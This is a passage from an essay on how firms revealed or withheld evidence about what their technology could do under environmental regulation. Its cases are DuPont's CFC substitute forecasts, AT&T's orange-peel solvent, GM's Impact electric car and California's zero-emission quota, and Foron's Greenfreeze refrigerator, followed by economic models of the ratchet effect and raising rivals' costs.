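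On 16 September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users that DuPont had helped set up in 1980, dropped its opposition to all controls. DuPont followed with a position statement, which Joseph Glas, head of its CFC business, sent out with a circular letter dated 26 September.

Most of DuPont's statement is about the science. The company still saw no immediate hazard, and it proposed limiting worldwide emissions rather than ending them. It discussed substitutes in a few sentences near the end. DuPont wrote that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise them, but it believed that alternatives could be "introduced in volume in a time-frame of roughly five years" if "the necessary incentives were provided".

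The five years covered toxicity tests, the design and construction of factories, and changes to customers' equipment. They would start only when the incentives were in place, but DuPont did not say what those incentives had to be, and it gave no price. It also repeated its 1980 finding that the known compounds would suit only some uses. The closest thing to a working product in the statement was CFC-22, a less damaging related compound that DuPont and others already made in large quantities. CFC-22 could replace the common refrigerant CFC-12 more widely, but only if someone developed refrigerators and air conditioners to run on it.

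Even with these conditions, the statement changed the argument, because DuPont had given up the technical claim for an important part of the market. By asking for incentives, it implied that substitutes would cost more and that no producer could sell them while rivals still offered CFCs. Its solution to this problem was a United Nations agreement that would bind everyone. Its remaining claim was about scale, which it had now quantified.

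The number did not stay still.

| Date | DuPont's estimate | Earliest year implied |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | Roughly five years to sell in volume, including changes to equipment | 1991 |
| By May 1987 | Five to six years to reach the market, not counting customers' time to switch | 1992 |
| September 1987 | Five to seven years before production could begin | 1992 |
| March 1988 | At least five years for key uses | 1993 |

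The September 1987 estimate comes from the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, which quoted a DuPont spokeswoman, Cathy Forte, just after governments adopted the treaty. She added that the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. So over 18 months, the expected wait for substitutes had grown by two years. DuPont could fairly reply that it was counting from when incentives began, and that there had been none before the treaty.

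The first estimate turned out to be the best one. Falkner reports that in 1989 DuPont said it would start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, sooner than any date in the table. This was only one chemical, and starting production is not the same as selling in volume, but the announcement suggests that the later estimates were too pessimistic.

### How officials used the five years

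Maxwell and Briscoe write that the case for ending CFCs became much stronger once the industry conceded that substitutes could be ready in five years. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, but DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years.

Officials also paid attention to DuPont's condition. The papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) include the EPA's argument that merely freezing CFC use would not bring in substitutes soon, because users had too many cheap ways to cut back. The agency thought they could avoid about 30 per cent of their use, weighted by its effect on ozone, for less than 15 cents a kilogram, at a time when CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75. It argued that the price of CFCs would not rise enough to make a new chemical worth producing unless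 governments cut use by half or more. A weak treaty would therefore not have created the incentives needed to test DuPont's forecast.

A background paper among the same White House papers was more sceptical, estimating that substitutes were five to ten years away and probably closer to ten. The known ways of making the new compounds gave low yields and a lot of partly toxic waste. Producers would not settle on a process until they were fairly sure that there was no better one, and they would probably put off the toxicity tests, which took three to four years, until then. Customers might then refuse to redesign anything before the tests were finished. The Office of Management and Budget seems to have written this paper, and National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) lists that office among the opponents of a strong treaty. The office had a motive to be pessimistic, but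 the reasoning was sound. DuPont's five-year estimate allowed for the same steps but assumed that they would go smoothly.

The treaty's timetable was longer than either five years or ten, so the difference between them mattered less. Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), a briefing by the chief American negotiator, came with a letter that Secretary of State George Shultz had sent to the attorney general on 1 June. Shultz understood from talks with industry that American companies could make a first cut of 20 per cent with existing products and processes. A further cut of 30 per cent would require substitutes, but it was 8 to 12 years away, which he thought gave the market time to produce them. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 followed this plan, freezing consumption from 1990, then cutting it by 20 per cent by mid-1994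 and by another 30 per cent by mid-1999.

A rough forecast was good enough for the ozone negotiators because they had almost 12 years before the last cut and could revise the treaty in the meantime. In 1973, Ruckelshaus had faced a deadline less than 18 months away.

DuPont's warning about price had little effect either. The company was not exaggerating, since a team of experts from five countries, assembled by the EPA, estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. But CFCs made up a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator or a computer. The president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that the benefits of the freeze and the first cut would be about 100 times the costs, so even a large error in the price of substitutes would not have made the costs exceed the benefits.

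European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because it had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty in order to exploit it. They agreed only to limits that left room for some growth. DuPont did have a head start, with more than 20 patent applications for alternatives immediately before and after the treaty, by Dialogue Earth's count. But there is little sign of a breakthrough. In March 1988 the company's environmental manager, Joseph Steed, said of HFC-134a that "there aren't any guarantees", and disclosed that a promising new solvent for electronics had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals before a two-year test was over.

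### A promise to stop

When the treaty was adopted, DuPont still argued that its limits were stricter than necessary because CFCs posed no imminent hazard. In February 1988, as the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records, three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, and it later gave the turn of the century as its target.

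The evidence that substitutes would work had hardly improved since 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that HFC-134a still faced at least five years of health and environmental tests. American factories had built 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers the year before, all with CFCs, and the manufacturers' trade association wanted assurance that a substitute would be available in commercial quantities. Even so, Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, called DuPont's announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available in the near future.

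Thomas was treating a commitment as if it were a test result. This was reasonable enough, because DuPont was giving up a business it dominated, which would have been reckless without some confidence in what came next. The announcement also helped bring about the move away from CFCs, because customers who had been waiting now had to plan to do without them.

Other companies' commitments worked the same way. Thirteen producers had agreed to share the toxicity tests on the new compounds instead of each running its own. Before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was selling it, carmakers jointly announced that they would use it in air conditioners as soon as they could get it. According to Andersen and colleagues, this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have forced them to.

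Falkner thinks DuPont's announcement did more than any political or scientific event to make a complete phase-out a serious prospect. A manager at ICI, DuPont's British rival, was less impressed, remarking in 1988 that everybody already knew these CFCs would go eventually, but ICI had not said so publicly before DuPont did. In June 1990, governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000.

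### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it followed the science. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, maintained that the company's view had always evolved with the best available information. Another manager told Congress that nobody had mentioned money in the week of the 1988 decision. The company's scientists did recommend both changes of position, and the ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere were new to everyone. But ICI and the French producer Atochem could read the same reports and did not take the lead. Falkner points out that the panel had not settled the question conclusively or prescribed a policy, so DuPont could have kept defending the treaty's 50 per cent cut.

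Science also does not explain the 1986 decision well, because DuPont was then still denying any immediate danger. It did concede that year that CFC sales were growing, which its officials told Linden they had not known before. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the industry's assurances that the market was mature, later called those assurances "lies".

The prospect of American rules explains the timing better. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court order required the agency to propose by May 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. DuPont remembered that the United States had acted almost alone in banning CFCs from spray cans. By Maxwell and Briscoe's figures, American producers had lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of that ban, while their European competitors went on selling. Steed and the Alliance's director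 both thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. An international treaty would at least burden foreign producers too, and in its statement DuPont asked that any new American rules be consistent with one.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and prices that had not risen in real terms for over a decade. The industry expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, a larger increase than DuPont quoted in public. Even if a company sold only 40 per cent as much of the substitutes as it had of CFCs, tripling the price would raise its revenue by a fifth. Few firms had the skill and money to make the substitutes, so a treaty would also raise rivals' costs, especially those of small producers in poorer countries.

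Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, describes the company's conduct as a plan to deny the problem, delay action, dominate the market for replacements and dump the old products on developing countries. Its best evidence is the company's own statement, made by Glas, that there was "tremendous market potential" when governments were about to regulate away 70 per cent of a $3 billion market. The case study also quotes Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, who thought producers backed the treaty because their patents on CFCs had run out. This argument is weak because the original patents dated from around 1930 and had expired long before 1986, and DuPont officials denied to Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played any role.

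The threat of American rules seems likelier to have changed DuPont's position in 1986 than a long-standing plan to profit from substitutes. A company with such a plan would hardly have abandoned its research for five years or asked for 20 to 30 years to make the change. DuPont was probably able to change its position because it expected to profit from whatever replaced CFCs. Falkner points out that it was gambling on developing new chemicals faster than its competitors.

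The motive affects how far an official should have trusted the forecast. A company that hopes to sell substitutes has a reason to say that they are possible. But DuPont also wanted a slow transition, which gave it a reason to overstate how long the substitutes would take. The five-year figure went against that second interest, so officials should have trusted it more than the company's assurances that there was no hurry.

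### A solvent made from orange peel

While DuPont was forecasting, one of the largest users of CFCs was developing its own replacement. Electronics factories used CFC-113 to wash flux, the sticky residue of soldering, off circuit boards, because a speck in the wrong place could disrupt a signal. The industry had long said it could not do without the chemical. Producers supported this claim, reporting that CFC-113 would be much harder to replace than the common refrigerants. The US military, the world's biggest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to clean with CFC solvents.

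In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T told a conference in Washington that it had a cleaner as effective as CFC-113. Its partner was Petroferm, a small research company in Florida. A year later, the Christian Science Monitor's *How Orange Rinds Help Save the Ozone* reported that the two had been working on the problem for six years, since before anyone had announced the ozone hole. Their solvent, BioAct EC-7, was made of terpenes, oils that Petroferm extracted mainly from the peel left over from making orange and grapefruit juice.

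By then AT&T was using EC-7. Petroferm's marketing manager, who had an interest in promoting the solvent, said that it cleaned better than CFCs and already competed on price. In an outside test, *Terpene vs. CFC Defluxing in Hybrid Circuits Manufacturing* (Osvalder, 1990) compared circuits cleaned with EC-7 and with CFC-113 and found EC-7 equal or, in some cases, better.

This demonstrated feasibility, as Honda had, but it was more persuasive because AT&T was a customer. Honda wanted to sell cars and Petroferm wanted to sell solvent, while AT&T had to use the solvent on its own circuit boards and take responsibility for any faults. AT&T also had reason to want good publicity, since the Natural Resources Defense Council had publicly named it in 1987 as one of the country's largest emitters of CFCs, but a company would not risk its products on a cleaner that did not work just for publicity.

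The demonstration was also narrow, since it proved nothing about refrigerators, and it came four months too late to influence the treaty. DuPont's forecast had covered far more of the market and arrived in time. But nobody had to guess when EC-7 would be ready, and it did not depend on passing a toxicity test like the one DuPont's own solvent had failed in the second year.

In August 1989 AT&T promised to halve its factories' CFC emissions by 1991 and end them by 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Pledges to Halt CFC Emissions by ’94* noted that the company would go on using CFCs in some processes, so long as none escaped. By then AT&T also had a way of making boards that eliminated a processing step. With the Canadian company Nortel and the EPA, it helped set up a cooperative through which electronics firms shared such methods. This sharing answered the scale claim, which one company's solvent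 could not do, because a factory in Thailand could copy a process without waiting for Petroferm to make more solvent from oranges. The American military, meanwhile, stopped insisting on CFCs.

Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. EC-7 accounts for only part of the drop, since many companies switched to water-based cleaners or to soldering that left nothing to clean. The environmental manager of one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that it had not waited for DuPont to find a new solvent because "the writing was on the wall" and the firm preferred to move at its own pace. CFC-113 had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

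## General Motors' electric car and Greenpeace's refrigerator, 1990–2011

DuPont expected to make money from whatever replaced CFCs, so the rules it helped bring about suited it fairly well. General Motors, by contrast, showed an electric car in January 1990 to improve its image, and by September California officials were citing it as evidence for a sales quota that the company did not want. California later cancelled the first five years of the quota before they began. In 1992, the campaign group Greenpeace deliberately set out to put an industry in the same position by paying a failing East German company to build a refrigerator that used neither CFCs nor the chemical industry's replacements for them. Within seven months, two of Germany's largest manufacturers were showing their own versions.

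### A prototype in Los Angeles

General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat battery car, at the Los Angeles Auto Show on 3 January 1990. The company's chairman, Roger Smith, said the car could reach 60 miles per hour in 8 seconds and travel 124 miles on one charge. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, traced what happened next through the regulator's papers and about 50 interviews. They point out that Smith was more cautious than people later remembered, because he said the company was about two-thirds of the way to a car it could produce and sell.

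Smith also admitted that the batteries were a problem. The Impact used lead-acid batteries, which he expected to last about 20,000 miles and cost $1,500 to replace. For someone driving 10,000 miles a year, that comes to $62.50 a month. Smith estimated that the car would cost about $30 a month more to run than a petrol car, presumably because savings on electricity and maintenance would offset some of the battery cost. If better batteries lasted 50,000 miles at the same price, they would cost $25 a month and the Impact would be slightly cheaper to run. But General Motors did not have such batteries, and Smith's sums apparently left out the price of the car.

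### How far the car shaped the quota

Collantes and Sperling found that the idea of requiring electric cars was older than Smith's speech, which is usually credited with giving it to the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. Don Drachand, who ran the board's vehicle emissions division, had decided well before the speech, possibly by 1988, that the state would eventually need cars with no exhaust, because petrol cars get dirtier as they age and Californians were driving more every year. But his staff had studied battery cars and seen little promise in them, and the early drafts of the board's new rules did not require any.

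Drachand and some colleagues then drove the Impact at a General Motors event and were greatly impressed. Collantes and Sperling conclude that this drive influenced the quota more directly than Smith's speech did. It gave officials the confidence to propose something they already wanted.

The car also helped the staff defend the proposal. California law did not let the board prescribe a technology, so the staff wrote a quota for "zero-emission vehicles" and then had to show that at least one kind of vehicle could qualify. In their supporting document, they said that General Motors planned to introduce the Impact by 1996 and that it performed as well as petrol cars, "although battery life is less than desired". They took their cost estimates from engineers at AeroVironment, a firm that had helped to develop the car. An electric car would cost an estimated $1,350 more than a petrol one, or $3,500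 more at worst. At the public hearing in September 1990, a member of staff again cited the Impact as evidence that good electric cars should be on sale by 1998.

The California Air Resources Board's resolution, attached to its *Response to Significant Environmental Issues* (1991), gives smog in Los Angeles as the reason for the quota and says the area was unlikely to meet the ozone standards without large numbers of zero-emission cars. The Impact was the main evidence that carmakers could meet the quota. Without the car, the board would probably still have tightened its limits for petrol cars that year, but its staff would have struggled to make a case for electric ones.

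The quota required 2 per cent of each large carmaker's new cars and lightest trucks to be zero-emission in the 1998 to 2000 model years, 5 per cent in 2001 and 2002, and 10 per cent from 2003. At first it covered seven companies. A company could pay $5,000 for each electric car it failed to sell, so one that sold none would have owed the equivalent of $100 for every vehicle covered in 1998 and $500 in 2003. California could realistically have collected this penalty, whereas nobody in the 1970s had believed that the federal government would shut down the American car industry.

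### Why the other carmakers kept fairly quiet

Board staff usually wanted at least one big carmaker on their side before they proposed a rule. They came close with Ford, which agreed not to oppose the quota openly if it started late and rose gradually. Managers at Ford and Chrysler privately thought General Motors was overselling the Impact. But they judged it unwise to fight the quota hard, because the world's largest carmaker had said it could build an electric car. Chrysler did tell the hearing that the necessary inventions would not arrive in time.

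The Impact was only part of the reason for this restraint. The quota was a small item in a large package, and the carmakers worried more about the package's limits for petrol cars, which would apply sooner. The board had also promised to review the quota every two years, so the carmakers could fight it later.

Andrew Wortman, a board member who had worked in industry, raised the sharpest objection. Citing a study for the Department of Energy, he said an owner would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months, and he asked how many people would do so. His figures come to at least $200 a month, more than three times Smith's. He proposed deleting the quota, but nobody seconded the motion.

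### The quota shrinks

In 1996 the California Air Resources Board cancelled the quotas for 1998 to 2002 to give the technology more time, and signed agreements with the seven carmakers instead. It kept the 10 per cent requirement for 2003, but weakened it in November 1998 by letting some cars with exhaust earn partial credit (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*, 1999). At a later review, the board upheld the quota but worried that electric cars were too scarce and too expensive, and that demand was uncertain (California Air Resources Board, *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*).

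Batteries were the main difficulty. A conventional lead-acid battery stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with roughly 2,000 for petrol, by Collantes and Sperling's figures. The board's staff knew that lead-acid would not be good enough, but they expected the electronics industry and the quota to produce a much better battery by 1998.

They were reasoning partly from the catalytic converter, which carmakers had also resisted and then fitted to millions of cars. The comparison was poor because a car with a converter drives much like a car without one, while the buyer of an electric car had to accept a short range, hours of recharging and a bill for new batteries. One person from the industry told Collantes and Sperling that the board was "mandating the way the customers would have to behave". This was a fair complaint, because the board had not studied how many people would buy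 such a car. The Impact showed that a carmaker could build a good electric car, but left open whether one buyer in fifty would choose it.

General Motors released the car as the EV1 in December 1996. It built only about 1,100, leased them to drivers, and later took them back and scrapped most of them. People still disagree about whether this was because few drivers wanted the car or because the company made little effort to find those who did.

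### What a cautious company would conclude

General Motors had expected the Impact to make up about 0.5 per cent of its sales. California's quota was four times that, which was more than the share of the Camaro, the company's best-selling comparable car in the state. The quota also forced General Motors' largest competitors into a market it already considered tiny. Some of its managers had foreseen that regulators could use Smith's statements against the company.

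Despite Smith's caveats, many of the officials and campaigners whom Collantes and Sperling interviewed remembered his speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996. A rival watching this could reasonably decide to keep its own prototypes in the laboratory. Regulators tend to tighten a rule once a firm shows that it can do better, which economists call the ratchet effect. Puller mentions that supporters of electric cars accused carmakers of suppressing fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation, but he reports this only as an accusation.

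General Motors also had reasons to keep showing prototypes. It wanted to look like a technical leader, and the Impact's supporters inside the company welcomed the quota because it helped them justify spending more on the car. Collantes (2006), in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, argues that carmakers compete too hard to hold back together for long, and that a regulator can take advantage of this. However, carmakers have sometimes managed to hold back together, as they did under the Detroit agreement of 1955.

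### Whether the quota did any good

Daniel Sperling, who directed a transport research institute at the University of California, Davis, thought the quota had "jump-started innovation". The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* quoted him when the EV1 went on sale and suggested that the car might never have reached showrooms without the quota. Years later, in KQED's *California's "Clean Car" Rules*, he conceded carmakers had missed the targets but said the quota had made them think seriously about electric drive. Sperling joined the board in 2007, so he is not a neutral judge of its work.

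In *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program*, Bedsworth and Taylor (2007) found that the programme had helped to put thousands of extremely clean cars on the road by 2007, though by very different means from those its creators intended. Their publisher, the Public Policy Institute of California, added that repeated changes to the programme had left businesses unsure what the state would require, which may have slowed innovation.

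The quota probably kept carmakers working on electric drive when they might otherwise have stopped, but nobody has measured the effect well. In 2021 the state auditor criticised the board for doing too little to find out how much each of its transport programmes reduced greenhouse gas emissions (Legal Planet, *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution*, 2023).

### A refrigerator from a company about to close

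West German trade associations had long said that developing household refrigerators without CFCs by the government's deadline was completely impossible, according to Wölfel's *Eine ökologische Innovation aus dem Erzgebirge*, a history based on the East German company's archives. But by 1992 the manufacturers had promised to give up CFCs from 1994. They planned to use HFC-134a, which DuPont was also promoting. It does not deplete the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas.

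Greenpeace wanted refrigerator manufacturers to use hydrocarbons instead, specifically propane and butane, the gases in camping stoves. Some refrigerators had used them in the 1930s, before CFCs replaced them. By 1990, two scientists in Dortmund, Harry Rosin and Hans Preisendanz, had tested a mixture of the two in laboratory refrigerators. Greenpeace offered the idea to every West German manufacturer, and all of them turned it down. They said a flammable gas did not belong in a kitchen, and they had already spent heavily on HFC-134a.

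DKK Scharfenstein, soon renamed Foron, was the company that said yes. It had been East Germany's largest refrigerator maker, but it lost most of its customers to western brands after German reunification in 1990. In 1991 it lost 70 million marks on sales of 71 million, and the Treuhand, the government agency that sold or closed East German state companies, was preparing to shut it down. Wölfel thinks the company would not have taken such a risk in better times.

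Foron also happened to have the insulation and compressors the project needed. Refrigerators of the time contained CFCs in both the cooling circuit and the bubbles of the insulating foam. Before 1990 Foron had used about 270 tonnes of CFC a year for foam and 184 tonnes as refrigerant. But it still insulated some refrigerators with polystyrene, which needed no CFCs. West German makers had abandoned polystyrene in the 1960s because it insulated slightly less well, and Foron's engineers had considered it outdated until Greenpeace noticed it at a trade fair in 1991. Foron also made its own compressors, so it did not have to persuade a supplier to try the new gas.

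### Twenty grams of gas

In a refrigerator, liquid refrigerant evaporates in pipes around the cabinet and absorbs heat from the food. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and the vapour turns back into a liquid in the pipes at the back, giving off the heat to the room. Propane and isobutane (a form of butane) move heat about as well as the CFC they replaced. Foron's first prototypes used a little more electricity than its ordinary models, but by August 1992 its engineers had adjusted the whole cooling system and cut consumption by about 10 per cent. The compressor needed no redesign and, unlike HFC-134a, the gas worked with ordinary oil.

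The serious objection to the refrigerator was that its gases could catch fire, and the answer was mainly that it held very little of them. Greenpeace's *Greenfreeze* (1993) gives the amount as no more than 20 grams. The gases burn only when each cubic metre of air contains at least about 40 grams of them. If all 20 grams leaked and spread evenly through a kitchen of 25 cubic metres, the concentration would be 0.8 grams per cubic metre, about a fiftieth of what a fire needs.

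The danger is a leak into the closed cabinet. In a 150-litre refrigerator, the same 20 grams would produce a concentration of about 130 grams per cubic metre, which can ignite, and a thermostat or light switch could supply the spark. Engineers can prevent this by sealing the switches or moving them outside, and by keeping pipe joints away from the food compartment. A mining safety institute in Freiberg with expertise in explosive gas tested Foron's refrigerator for the inspection body TÜV and confirmed it was safe to use.

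### Seven months

Greenpeace ordered ten prototypes for 26,000 marks and arranged to show one to the press with Foron on 16 July 1992. Two days before, the Treuhand told Foron to cancel. On the evening of 15 July, Foron's managing director, Eberhard Günther, telephoned the official in charge of closing the company and threatened to tell the journalists who had forbidden the event, then resign in front of them. The official flew in by helicopter the next day and, after several hours of argument, agreed to support the refrigerator.

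Greenpeace then spent about 100,000 marks on advertising and collected about 65,000 advance orders in four weeks. The mail-order company Neckermann ordered 20,000 of these, although the refrigerator was still a prototype without a safety certificate. The orders let Greenpeace show manufacturers that customers were waiting, which outsiders can seldom do. California's board had no comparable evidence of demand for the Impact.

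Seven western brands, including Bosch, Siemens and Miele, sent dealers a leaflet warning that Foron's refrigerator might explode. But in February 1993, a month before Foron began mass production, Bosch-Siemens and Liebherr exhibited hydrocarbon refrigerators of their own. The warning had some basis, since the gas does burn, but the companies evidently found they could manage the risk. By the end of that year all German manufacturers were changing over to hydrocarbons, and Foron had sold 100,000 refrigerators between March and September, according to Down To Earth's *The Greenfreeze revolution* (1993).

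Rivals could move this fast partly because nobody held a patent on the design. Wölfel explains that Foron had invented neither the gas mixture nor the insulation, so it had no exclusive right to either. Bosch-Siemens therefore did not need a licence from Foron, as Ford had from Honda. Bosch-Siemens still had to press German compressor makers, who had only just developed models for HFC-134a and did not want to make a third kind. Because there was no patent, rivals also could not object that a rule based on the design would give Foron a monopoly.

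Foron, however, lost its lead within a year, before it could recover what it had spent on research and new production. It was bankrupt by the summer of 1996, and its factory closed for good in 2002. A patent might have helped, but Wölfel also blames high production costs, a shortage of capital and weak marketing, problems the company had before it met Greenpeace. Like the suppliers who won California's certificates in 1964, Foron showed that the technology worked and then lost the market to larger firms.

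### The American delay

Hydrocarbon refrigerators spread from Germany to much of the world. The Renewable Energy Institute's *Nexus of Survival* puts their number at over 650 million. But the EPA did not approve them for American homes until December 2011, almost 19 years after Foron started producing them.

The German tests had no legal force in the United States. Since 1990 American law had required the EPA to review substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, so someone had to apply and submit evidence about fire risk. For years American manufacturers, which unlike Foron had something to lose, had little reason to apply. They had converted their factories to HFC-134a, which the EPA already accepted, and a kitchen fire could have led to expensive lawsuits.

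The design of American refrigerators was also a reason for caution. They were bigger than German ones and needed more gas, and many had electric defrost heaters that could ignite a leak. A test of a small refrigerator with 20 grams of gas did not show whether a large one would be safe, just as Honda's small cars had not shown what a Chevrolet could do. The EPA eventually allowed up to 57 grams of isobutane in a household refrigerator, nearly three times the German charge.

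Expert opinion may have added to the delay. Andersen and colleagues write that the ozone treaty's refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons and failed to see that good engineering could make flammable gases safe. Stephen Andersen had helped lead the panel above that committee, so he was partly criticising his own organisation. The Open University's *Working with our environment* notes that some companies that called chemical substitutes the only solution owned patents on them.

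It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. The size of American refrigerators justified new tests, but tests do not take 19 years, and by 2011 engineers could have consulted the safety record of many millions of refrigerators in use abroad. The most likely explanation is that no large American manufacturer wanted an answer until late in that period. According to *Greenfreeze*, a later page from Greenpeace's American branch, American emissions of HFCs from all sources rose by about 250 per cent between 1990 and 2013. Household refrigerators accounted for only part of the increase.

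## When firms reveal what they can do and when they hide it

Neither General Motors nor Foron profited much from its demonstration. Since the 1980s economists have modeled when a company gains by showing that it can meet a stricter rule. In these models, it gains when the rule costs its rivals much more than it costs the company. A cheap method that anyone can copy doesn't create this advantage, so its inventor has little commercial reason to want a rule based on it, even if the method would benefit the public.

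### Research that makes the rule stricter

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) presents an early model. As Puller describes it, the companies in an industry choose how much research to do as if they were one firm. The regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could invent. As a result, the industry does too little research. If the industry has not found a cheap method by the deadline, the regulator will probably relax the rule, and the regulator cannot easily tell whether the engineers failed or hardly tried.

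An industry can also lose money by finding a cheaper way to comply, if the regulator responds by tightening the rule. Suppose a rule costs an industry $50 million a year, and research costing $10 million a year would reduce that to $20 million. If the rule stays the same, the research saves three times what it costs. But if the regulator sees the lower bill and tightens the rule until compliance costs $45 million, the industry spends $10 million a year to save $5 million. This is the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, compare it to prisoners of war learning not to work hard in their first weeks, because the guards would then expect the same amount every day.

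This reasoning implies that no company would ever prepare for a technology-forcing standard, because the government would always give way. But American carmakers did eventually fit catalysts, as Kleit (1988) points out in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*. His explanation is that a government is several bodies with different interests. The president may want to relax a rule that has become too expensive, but the agency that runs it and the congressional committee that wrote it want it enforced, so a company cannot be sure the rule will be relaxed.

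Kleit's model gives the share of the ideal early investment that a company will make in the final round before a deadline:

share = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance that the government will relax the rule, and a and b measure how expensive it is to comply through early research and through last-minute changes, respectively. If last-minute changes are three times as expensive as early research and the company sees a 50 per cent chance of relief, it still invests 80 per cent of the ideal amount. At an 80 per cent chance of relief, it invests half the ideal amount. Only a company certain of relief invests nothing, so a threat that officials may not carry out can still produce a good deal of research.

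Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné recommend using that uncertainty deliberately. In their model, the government does best by threatening to regulate at any time, with a probability that falls as the company completes each stage of its research. If the government promises to wait until the industry is ready, the industry has a reason to delay. A government that worries too openly about its own companies' competitiveness ends up, in their phrase, "taken hostage". But they model a single domestic company, and Yao models an industry that acts as one, so neither model includes a rival that might act against the industry's shared position.

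### Profiting from a rival's costs

A company can gain from a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked this out for a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Unlike a price war, which loses money at first in the hope of later profits, raising competitors' costs pays immediately because they sell less and the market price goes up. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

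Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If customers can easily do without the product, the price hardly moves and the firm gains little. Salop and Scheffman were writing about antitrust law, so they counted higher prices as a loss and had no reason to count benefits such as cleaner air, which can make a safety rule worth having even when it raises rivals' costs.

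American fuel economy rules divided carmakers in this way. Puller reports that in the 1980s General Motors and Ford generally opposed a standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, while Chrysler, which had stopped making most of its large cars, favoured it. Chrysler's 1984 cars already averaged 27.8, compared with 25.8 for Ford's and 24.9 for General Motors'. The carmakers that were behind asked for relief in 1984 and 1985. According to Kleit, the government granted it only when the model years in question were starting, too late for anyone to redesign a car. It lowered the 1986 standard to 26, and Chrysler lost most of the advantage it had gained by preparing.

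### When somebody wants the truth known

An official might learn the truth from companies with opposed interests by listening to all of them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works, assuming that companies can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, as with a stove that a laboratory can test. An official who knows what evidence a company should have can treat silence as a bad sign, because a manufacturer that will not publish a test result probably got a poor one. Such an official may learn everything from a single company.

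An official who does not know what to ask for is in a weaker position. Competition among informants is generally not enough to help, because several companies may all want to hide the same fact. It works much better when the parties' interests are sharply opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

When a rule is infeasible, the condition usually holds, because every company in the industry will gladly show its failed tests. When a rule is feasible, the official needs somebody who has the evidence and gains from presenting it. California had the makers of exhaust devices in 1964, and the EPA had Honda in 1972. The result covers only evidence that an official can check, so it doesn't help with forecasts, such as what a filter will cost in five years.

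BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen are a recent example of firms with a shared interest in silence. The three German carmakers agreed on how thoroughly to clean diesel exhaust, including how big to make the tank for the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, modelled the European car market from 2007 to 2018. They found that breaking the rules together greatly reduced the penalties each company could expect. The companies and their customers gained, but the extra pollution left society between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion worse off. Jing Li, one of the economists, told MIT Sloan that the customers' gain made this an unusual antitrust case, since most cartels harm their customers.

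The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for taking part in a cartel with Daimler. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Immunity for the first company to confess gave Daimler a reason to disclose what all three had wanted to hide. Without such a reward, whether a company speaks up depends mostly on how a rule would affect its profits.

### Puller's game in four stages

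Puller put the fear of a tighter rule and the hope of hurting a rival into one model. It has four stages:

1. The regulator announces a standard that every company will have to meet. At this point the standard may be too expensive to be worth enforcing.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on finding a cheaper way to comply.
3. The regulator looks at the results and may tighten or relax the standard, choosing the level that is best for society as a whole.
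4. The companies see the final standard and compete for customers.

Everyone in the model knows everyone else's costs, and customers do not care whether the product is clean. Each company works backwards, asking first what profit it would make in the last stage under each possible standard, then how its research would change the standard. More research lowers its own cost of complying and may raise its rival's cost by leading to a stricter standard. But a stricter standard also raises the company's own costs, some of the research leaks to the rival, and it has to pay for the research.

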